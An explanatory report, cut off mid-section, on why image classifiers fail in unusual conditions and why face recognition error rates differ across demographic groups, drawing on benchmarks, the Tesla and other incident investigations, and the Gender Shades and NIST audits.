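# Why image classifiers fail in unusual light and context, and why face recognition errs more for some groups

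## How a machine labels an object and matches a face

Image classifiers and face recognition systems are computer programs that learn from example photographs. An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cow" or "traffic light", to an image. A face recognition system scores how alike the faces in different photographs are, and the operator uses the score to decide whether they show the same person. Cars, hospitals, phones, border gates and police forces use one or the other. On standard tests the best programs score above 90%, in some cases above 99%. But classifiers mislabel everyday objects in odd light or surroundings, and many face systems make more errors on some groups of people than on others. How developers build the programs and what the tests measure explain much of this.

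### Training and testing a classifier

A developer starts with a large set of photographs that people have already labelled. The program is these days a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image's pixel values and puts out one score per label. At first the scores are random. A training procedure compares them with the correct label, changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have raised that label's score, and repeats this over the whole set many times. Nobody specifies what a cow looks like, so the procedure strengthens any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label, whether the pattern is on the cow or in the grass behind it.

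To test the model with the holdout method, the developer holds back some of the labelled images and counts how often the model gets them right. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the average error on the held-out images is a good estimate of the error on new images if the held-out images played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from one fixed source, and are numerous enough. The score therefore estimates how well the model will do only on more images from that source.

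Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images. The best known is ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version most people mean. It has 1,000 categories (120 of them breeds of dog), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk voted on whether each one showed the category. The team gathered the validation and test images in the same way as the training images. This suits the holdout method, but it means that few test images differ much in kind from the training images.

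In the annual ImageNet contest, a model got five guesses per image, and reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is right, is the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They also rechecked the validation labels, judged about 12% of them wrong, and found that a third of the images fit more than one label. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five errors in 1,500 test images, but the newer effort also revised the category definitions, so the two counts do not measure exactly the same thing. On the corrected labels, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, report an accuracy of 84.9% for ResNet50, an older classifier that many studies use as a baseline, and 91.5% for the best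 of the 16 models they tried.

Half of those 16 were vision-language models, which train on images and text together. Such a model turns the picture and each candidate name into a list of numbers, then picks the name whose list is closest to the picture's. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels, and the best one reached 88.6%.

A plain classifier also cannot answer "none of these". Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 categories, and tried a range of add-on methods for catching them. With the methods tuned to accept 95% of the images that do belong to a category, even the best combination accepted 51% of those that don't.

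### When the images come from somewhere else

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats each camera, hospital or region as a separate source of images. A shift then means that the training set mixes these sources in different proportions from the images the model is used on.

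Sometimes a classifier is used in conditions its training set lacked, such as images from a new hospital or wildlife camera, or an unfamiliar kind of weather, light, background or viewpoint. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, measured such changes one at a time. They collected photographs of ten kinds of object that differed from the training images in only one respect. ResNet50 scored 85.2% on familiar images, and its score fell by 16.0 points in unfamiliar weather and by 6.5 in unfamiliar surroundings. Newer models do better, but the method shows that "unusual conditions" includes several problems, some more severe than others.

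In other cases the training set includes every group, and only the mix of people or places changes. A good average can then hide poor results on a group that supplied few examples. Koh and colleagues report a classifier of land use in satellite images that was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although both regions were in the training data. The line between changed conditions and a changed mix is not sharp. If one training photograph in ten thousand shows a street at night, the training set technically includes night scenes, but too few to make a practical difference.

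*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set, built by closely following the original method, on which models were less accurate but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka find the same pattern across several other collections of photographs, and conclude that ImageNet scores are much better evidence of which model is better than of how accurate a model will be. The ranking is less reliable for images less like web photographs. In *BioBench* (2025), a set of nine tasks on scientific images, ImageNet scores explained only about a third of the variation among 46 models, and in about 22% of pairs, the model with the higher ImageNet score did worse.

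A held-out score can mislead. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examines a benchmark of children's chest X-rays for pneumonia. Within the training pool, properties of the image files alone were nearly enough to predict the diagnosis, but they failed on the separate official test set. Pooling all the X-rays and splitting them at random would have put the same giveaway in both the training and test images, producing an excellent score.

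*BREEDS* (2020) lists deliberate attacks alongside natural corruptions as kinds of shift. In a deliberate attack, someone computes a change to an image to force a wrong label, which is a different problem from failure under natural conditions.

### From a face to a similarity score

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, which would not work for faces because the system has to handle people who were not in its training set. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the network trains on photographs labelled by identity but learns a general method for turning any face into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for two photographs of one person more similar and the lists for different people less similar.

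In use, the steps run as follows.

1. A detector finds the face in the image and marks a few landmarks, such as the eyes.
2. The software crops the face and warps it into a standard position.
3. The network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, known as a vector or template.
4. The software compares this vector with the vector of another face and computes a similarity score.
5. If the score is above the match threshold, the system reports a possible match.

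da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a paper that argues for abolishing the technology, gives the sizes for a typical modern system. A surveillance scene of about two million pixel values shrinks to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and then to one score. That score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Whatever the camera failed to record at the start is missing from every later step.

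### Analysis, verification and identification

Public debate often confuses three tasks. Face analysis guesses an attribute, such as gender or age, from one face without establishing who the person is. It is a form of classification or estimation and works differently from recognition. Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, for example by comparing a traveller's face with the passport photograph. Face identification searches a database for the person in one image.

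Grother and colleagues object that many people cite two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, though neither study tested it. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) makes the same objection to the press coverage. Separate tests did find gaps between groups in face recognition as well.

In an identification search, the image of the unknown person is the probe image and the stored, named faces are the reference database. Police may search a stored image after an event (retrospective facial recognition) or scan passers-by against a watchlist as they walk past (live facial recognition). The two recognition tasks have their own error rates:

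| Rate | Task | Out of all | Share in which |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Verification | comparisons between different people | the score is above the threshold |
| False non-match rate | Verification | comparisons of the same person | the score is below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Identification | searches for people who are not in the database | the system still returns a candidate above the threshold |
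| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Identification | searches for people who are in the database | the system returns the right person |

A difference in any of these rates between groups defined by race, sex, age or skin tone is a demographic differential.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates and found the right person in 91.9% of searches. At 0.70, it found the right person 99.8% of the time, but 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the database produced a candidate.

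Some investigators set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. Every search then returns 50 candidates, even if the person sought is not in the database. The FPIR is therefore 100%, and avoiding a false match depends entirely on whoever reviews the list.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. After a false non-match at a gate, the traveller has to try again. A false candidate in a police search affects someone in the database, who may have no connection with the event and may not know about the search.

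### Why the size of the database matters

Let f be the false match rate and N the number of people in the database, and suppose the person in the probe image is not among them. One comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false candidate is what remains:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

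NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and a shortcut, N × f, which works when the product is small.

The National Physical Laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images, so N is 180,000. If f is one in a million, the chance of at least one false candidate is about 16%. If f is one in 100,000, the chance is about 83%, and a search returns 1.8 false candidates on average. If two groups of people had these false match rates, hardly anyone would notice the difference when a phone makes a single comparison, because both risks are tiny. In the database search, the first group would have a false candidate in about one search out of six, and the second in about five out of six.

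Rates of this order occur in testing. For one table in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running comparison of algorithms, the testers set each threshold to give an overall false match rate of one in 100,000. A large search needs a much lower rate. The British police software had an FPIR of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, and solving the formula for f gives roughly one in 6.6 million.

But real searches depart from the formula. The comparisons are not fully independent. The filler images that made up nearly all of the British test database came from only about 116,000 people, and if one picture of a lookalike scores high, that person's other pictures probably will too. Some search algorithms do not make N separate comparisons, and NIST warns that the formula does not apply to this "significant minority". A few of them keep the FPIR steady as the database grows, and only trial searches can measure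 their errors.

f also varies between pairs of faces. According to *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), false matches are more likely between people of the same demographic group, so a search carries more risk for a group that makes up much of the database. In the extreme case, false matches happen only within a group. If the rate is one in a million for every group, a person whose group makes up 150,000 of the 180,000 faces in the database has a 14% chance of a false candidate, and a person whose group makes up the other 30,000 has a 3% chance. This difference comes entirely from the make-up of the database, because the algorithm's false match rate is the same within both groups.

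A bigger database also makes the false candidates more convincing. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several studies in which the best-scoring wrong face resembled the probe more closely as the database grew. This makes the result harder for an officer or witness to judge.

### Four explanations

Researchers give four main explanations for the failures with objects and faces. The first is that the training data leave out certain people, places and conditions. NIST says that under-representation of a group may cause false matches. The second is that models learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general, such as the grass behind a cow. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), all 35 models named the missing object more often than chance from the background alone. The third is that light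 and the camera can remove information before the model receives the image, as when under-exposure of a dark-skinned face leads to a missed match. The fourth, which applies only to faces, is that the size of the error gap between groups depends on the match threshold, which most operators set at one value for everybody.

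## Recorded failures with objects, roads and public spaces

It is hard to tell which of these explanations applies to a failure outside the laboratory. An investigator usually has one event to study rather than a thousand test images, and the company keeps its model and training data private. Several people and devices may also have contributed to the outcome. Official and company accounts of the five cases below, from 2015 to 2025, establish much of what happened but less about why.

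### Google Photos, 2015

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app sorted a user's pictures into albums labelled by subject, such as "skyscrapers". A couple of months later, software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas" (The New York Times, *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023).

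Google apologised, tried to correct the model, and then removed the label altogether. An executive promised longer-term work, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google said its training data had included too few photographs of Black people. In 2015 Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, also mentioned trouble with skin tones and lighting, and said that the app had once tagged people of all races as dogs. These explanations could both be true, since a training set can have few dark-skinned faces and many of those can be badly exposed. The training set is not public, so outsiders cannot check how much each problem contributed.

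This error would barely change a benchmark score, because top-1 accuracy counts labelling a person as an ape the same as confusing two breeds of dog.

In 2018, WIRED tested whether the block was still there (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" from searches and tags after the incident, and that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for "black man" or "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, and "African american" returned a grazing antelope. Five years later, The New York Times found that Google's app still could not find gorillas, and neither could Apple's.

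The tests show that in 2023 Google still preferred an app that could not find gorillas to the risk of repeating the mistake. They do not show whether Google ever fixed the underlying model, because the app behaves the same way in either case while the label is blocked.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the semitrailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown.

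Two federal agencies investigated: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations. The car's data showed that Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. The automatic emergency braking system neither warned him nor braked, and Brown did not brake or steer.

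Tesla first said publicly, in June 2016, that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. By that account, the crash was a failure of light and contrast. The NTSB found instead that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path and that the system could not do so, according to a summary in ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety. If that is right, the colour of the trailer and the brightness of the sky may have made no difference to the software.

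A second crash supports this reading. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver, Jeremy Banner. The crash happened before sunrise, so there was no bright sky behind the trailer. Again the car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically. Tesla told NHTSA that it had not designed these functions to activate for crossing traffic.

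The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Williston crash was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it traced to over-reliance on the automation (NTSB summary; full report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). The board also criticised the design that made such reliance possible. BloombergNEF reported from the hearing that Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads of this kind, yet the software allowed automatic steering at up to 90 mph. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the system "worked as designed" but that the design covered only limited tasks in a limited range of environments. NHTSA closed its own inquiry without finding a defect (*Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

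So the Williston crash is weaker evidence for the light-and-camera explanation than people often assume. Nobody knows whether Brown looked up and failed to make out the trailer, or never looked up. As for the software, the evidence better supports the explanation that its designers had not built it to handle crossing trucks.

### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

A later NHTSA investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, which also works on city streets. Despite the name, the driver has to supervise it. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes in which such systems were in use, and the agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four such reports. It covers about 2.4 million vehicles. In each crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility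 Conditions* (2024), a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The investigation now focuses on this software. Any camera loses information when it points into a low sun, and drivers can compensate only if they know this has happened. A driving system that cannot detect the loss has much the same weakness as a classifier that cannot answer "none of these", but there is less time to correct the error.

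On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one other injury, and the inquiry covered 3,203,754 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency also had six more recent incidents to analyse.

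Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the pedestrian's death, which had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the degradation detection update or which cars had it.

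The agency's next step was a letter with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. Several of them bear directly on the competing explanations:

- How many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data that Tesla used to train and test the warning software? A very small number would point to the training data.
- At what distance can the hardware detect and classify an object in clear air, in fog, in smoke and in direct sunlight? If the range collapses in glare, more training examples may not help much.
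- What lies behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"? NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a system that uses only cameras.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate, including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

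Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Shortly before then, the agency extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, according to *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, but this one could still close without a recall.

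There is fairly strong evidence that these crashes happened in poor visibility with FSD in use, and that warnings came late or not at all. It is less clear that impaired cameras caused every crash, because human drivers also struggle to see through glare and dust, and an attentive one might have hit some of the same vehicles. That radar would have prevented any of the crashes is also an inference, at least until the agency publishes more of what Tesla has told it.

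### Reflective clothing at night

On a test track, researchers can repeat a scenario with one thing changed, which crash investigators cannot do. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published night-time tests of automatic braking for pedestrians. Its researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester towards a dummy crossing the road, and changed the dummy's clothes and the street lighting between runs.

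The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in most of their runs. Their braking was worse when the dummy wore reflective strips like those road workers wear than when it wore plain black clothing. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run.

Because the researchers controlled the clothing, the tests show that the strips made the difference for those two cars, but not why. The IIHS suggested that the moving strips, which help human drivers recognise a walking person, probably confused the two systems, but it did not examine their software. Bright bands in the headlights may break up the outline of a body, or the training images may have contained few people dressed this way. The Subaru's result shows that the task is possible at night with the equipment of an ordinary family car. Other researchers have tested detectors on pedestrians with different skin tones.

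### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

The fifth case is a false alarm. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of crisps. The school's software, made by Omnilert, searches security camera footage for guns, and it raised an alert. Police officers arrived with their weapons drawn, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no gun.

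The school district's security staff had reviewed the alert, seen no weapon and cancelled it before the police came. The principal did not realise they had cancelled it and contacted the school's police officer, who called the county police. Omnilert acknowledged the false detection but said the process had worked as intended, because the software's job was to pass possible threats to people for rapid checking.

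That defence is partly right. The human review did reach the correct answer, but the person who acted either did not receive the cancellation or did not register it. The software supplied a false lead and people responded by sending armed police, much as false leads from some face searches have led to wrongful arrests. But the police would not have come without the alert, and a school that installs such a system should expect some messages to be missed. Nobody has established publicly what set off the alert. The student said he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out, and the police told him that the picture looked like a gun. The shape of his hand, the folds of the bag and the quality of the image are all plausible causes.

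### Why incidents do not add up to a rate

The low sun, turning truck, reflective jacket and snack in these cases were all ordinary, even if they were rare or missing in the images the developers used. In most of the cases, a safeguard against such errors also failed. Brown was supposed to supervise Autopilot but was relying on it instead. FSD's software for warning the driver did so late or not at all. The school's reviewers made the correct decision, but the police were called anyway. The harm from a misreading depends heavily on these safeguards, which no image benchmark measures.

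The cars missed real objects, while the gun detector reported a gun that wasn't there. As with a match threshold, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A driving system that brakes for every possible obstacle will often brake for nothing, and NHTSA has asked Tesla what it gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

Collecting and counting more such cases would not reliably show how often these systems fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the system could have failed, and a list of incidents doesn't reliably provide either number.

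The count of failures is incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also depends on definitions. For its July letter, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged during the crash or in the 15 seconds before it. This includes some crashes in which the driver had already taken over, and a shorter window would exclude some of them. Near misses are not counted. Alerts that reviewers cancel without further trouble rarely reach the news, and a mislabelled photograph is recorded as an incident only if someone notices it and complains.

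Records of failures often don't include how many times the system faced the same conditions. To use two invented mileages, if FSD had driven 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust over the period of the nine crashes, the rate would be one crash per 1.1 million miles, but if it had driven a billion, the rate would be one per 111 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help, but that request does not separate miles in fog from miles in clear weather. To judge whether the rate was bad, the agency would also need the rate for human drivers in the same conditions. And because Tesla keeps changing the software, a rate calculated from old crashes may describe a version that few cars still run.

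The IIHS tests avoid most of this because the researchers counted every run, including those in which the car stopped in time. The tests give a failure rate, but only for three cars and one dummy on a test track.

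## Recorded failures with faces: the audits of 2018 and 2019

Like the IIHS track tests, an audit of face software counts successes as well as failures, so it yields an error rate. The three best-known audits appeared in 2018 and 2019. Two tested programs that predict a person's sex from a photograph, and the third tested programs that recognise people. The audits covered software from 2017 to 2019, so their scores are no guide to what companies sell now. But they established that error rates can differ greatly between groups, and people still cite them.

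Klare and colleagues (2012) had already found that face recognition systems used by US law enforcement were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30, as Buolamwini and Gebru recount in *Gender Shades* (2018).

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, started from a weakness in the standard tests. One set of celebrity photographs, long the gold standard for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The US government intended its own set, IJB-A, to be geographically diverse. When the two researchers labelled its 500 people by skin type, they found that 79.6% were lighter-skinned. Only 22 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a program could get all of them wrong and still score 95.6%.

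They therefore built a new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because women hold many of the seats there and their people's skin colours tend to fall near opposite ends of the range. Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled the portraits by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators judged sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only "male" and "female" because the commercial programs offered no other labels.

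The researchers classified skin using the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to help judge the risk of skin cancer. A label based on a photograph can easily be one type out, so they merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". The finished set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

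The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, mostly in white populations. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) notes that it represents dark skin poorly, and many researchers now prefer the newer Monk scale. The main results of Gender Shades depend less on the scale's finer divisions because they use only two broad skin-tone groups.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Software developers could send each service a photograph and get back a label. The table gives the share of each group that each service assigned to the wrong sex.

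| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them shares of the faces that received a given label. They add up to the overall rates only as shares of each group.)

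The bottom row does not show how uneven the errors were. Darker-skinned women appeared in about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of the mistakes. IBM's service misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. These groups are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Only IBM's service reported a confidence score for each label, and its scores were lowest for darker-skinned women.

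Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain its errors. But the only possible answers were "male" and "female", and a program that tends to answer "male" in uncertain cases will classify nearly all the men correctly while misclassifying more women. Among darker-skinned people, Face++ misclassified about 93 women as men and about two men as women. Each company had set the threshold between the two answers, and customers could not change it. A different threshold would have shifted some of the errors from women to men.

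Differences between the countries' photographs were probably not the main cause of the gap in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and light, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. Its 437 portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included people of both skin groups, though only about 27 were of lighter-skinned women, so a single mistake would have added nearly four points to that group's error rate. The services misclassified none of the lighter-skinned women, but Microsoft's misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, Face++'s 36.0% and IBM's 33.1%.

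The same camera and lighting could still have recorded dark skin less well. Grother and colleagues report that, after publication, people suspected under-exposed portraits of dark-skinned people were the cause. IBM investigated and concluded that skin type by itself had a "minimal effect" on the program's decision, though the company had an interest in the answer. Buolamwini and Gebru did not blame skin colour alone either. They thought darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data.

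The audit showed that commercial face analysis could work almost perfectly for one group and fail for a third of another. It did not test face recognition, and Buolamwini and Gebru left it to future work to find out whether recognition had a similar problem.

### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objections

The companies received the results on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the public did. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018.

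Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between a service's best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM, which still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. No group's error rate rose, and every company's overall error rate fell.

These were the same photographs, so most of them must already have contained enough information to classify the face. That is strong evidence against under-exposure as the main cause of the original errors, at least for Microsoft and Face++. The companies attributed much of the improvement to broader training data, but they did not publish the data and may also have changed the software in other ways.

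Some of the improvement may also be specific to this test. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company, but parliaments publish them, and the paper describes the set in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. IBM built a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the audit. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer.

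Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its Rekognition service to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. These error rates resemble those of the named companies before the first audit, which fits the idea that bad publicity drove the named companies' improvement. But nobody had run the same test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving at the same pace from a worse start.

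Amazon called the paper "misleading" in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post by its cloud division, AWS. The post says that the accuracy of such a system depends on what it predicts and how confident it is in the prediction. In longer extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, Amazon adds that the results did not match its own extensive testing. According to Campus Safety's *Is Amazon’s Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?*, Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's AI business, said that the researchers had not used the latest version of Rekognition and that results for face analysis could not support any conclusion about face recognition. The think tank ITIF complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that virtually all the newspaper coverage treated the two technologies as one.

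On that point Amazon was right, and the researchers later warned against assuming that an improvement in gender classification carries over to recognition. They added that NIST had since found large gaps in recognition too. This answers the suggestion that the whole problem was confined to face analysis, but it cannot settle the matter for Rekognition, because Amazon was not among the developers whose algorithms NIST tested. (The American Civil Liberties Union's test of Rekognition on members of Congress did use recognition, and there the dispute was about the match threshold.)

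The other objections are weaker. The researchers accepted that later audits should examine how results change with the confidence threshold a customer sets, and IBM's two figures suggest that this can matter a great deal. But a developer who used the service in the ordinary way got a label for every face, and the researchers measured those labels. They tested the version available to customers in August 2018. A newer version may well have done better, but customers had been getting the older one until then.

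In June 2020, during widespread protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its face recognition technology until there was a federal law governing it.

### NIST tests recognition itself

Grother and colleagues set out to measure in face recognition what the MIT studies had measured in face analysis. Their report of December 2019 covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers, most of them companies, and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from four US government collections:

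- police mugshots
- portraits from applications for immigration benefits
- visa photographs
- photographs of travellers at the border, which officials take quickly and which often fall short of the standards for portraits.

The mugshots came with race labels, but the other collections recorded only country of birth. For those, the team used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace gives some indication of ancestry.

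The size of the collections matters because false matches are rare. To measure differences between groups, the team compared about 442,000 application portraits with a similar number of portraits of other people, making 195 billion comparisons for each of 126 verification algorithms. They set each algorithm's threshold on mugshots, at a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, and kept it fixed for every group. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold until every group has the same false match rate, which hides the differences between groups.

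False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. On the application portraits they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With one of the more accurate algorithms, the false match rate was 4.6 in 100,000 for same-sex pairs of Polish people and 240 in 100,000 for same-sex pairs of Vietnamese people. Women had higher rates than men, usually by a factor of two to five, and children and the elderly had higher rates than the middle-aged.

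These disadvantages multiply. When the thresholds for a cluster of algorithms were set to give a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 for white men, the rate was about 12 in 100,000 for Eastern European women and about 300 in 100,000 for West African women. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

In the application portraits, Somali faces usually had the highest false match rates. The team suspected faulty records, since one person listed under two names looks like a false match. But the rates were also high when Somalis were compared with Ethiopians, where such duplicates are unlikely. Head coverings might explain some false matches among Somali women, but Somali men, who rarely wore them in the photographs, also had high rates. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. When the threshold was set to give white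 men a false match rate of 10 in 100,000, the same accurate algorithm's rate was 68 times as high for American Indian women, at 680 in 100,000, and 47 times as high for American Indian men. Black and Asian women had rates roughly ten times those of white men.

All of these rates come from comparing people of similar background. Older tests paired people at random, so most pairs differed in sex, age or ancestry and were easy to tell apart. Matching the pairs on all three raised the false match rate more than tenfold in every country. A rate from random pairs therefore reflects a much easier task than telling apart two people who could plausibly be mistaken for each other.

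Missed matches, or false non-matches, varied much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three. The ranking of the groups also depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and Black people had the lowest. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest rates, especially older people. Women and younger people often had higher rates, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues advise against any general statement about sex and age.

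In the mugshot collection, one kind of error was more common for Black people than for white people and the other was, if anything, slightly less common, a difference that a single accuracy figure cannot show.

### Why the two kinds of error followed different patterns

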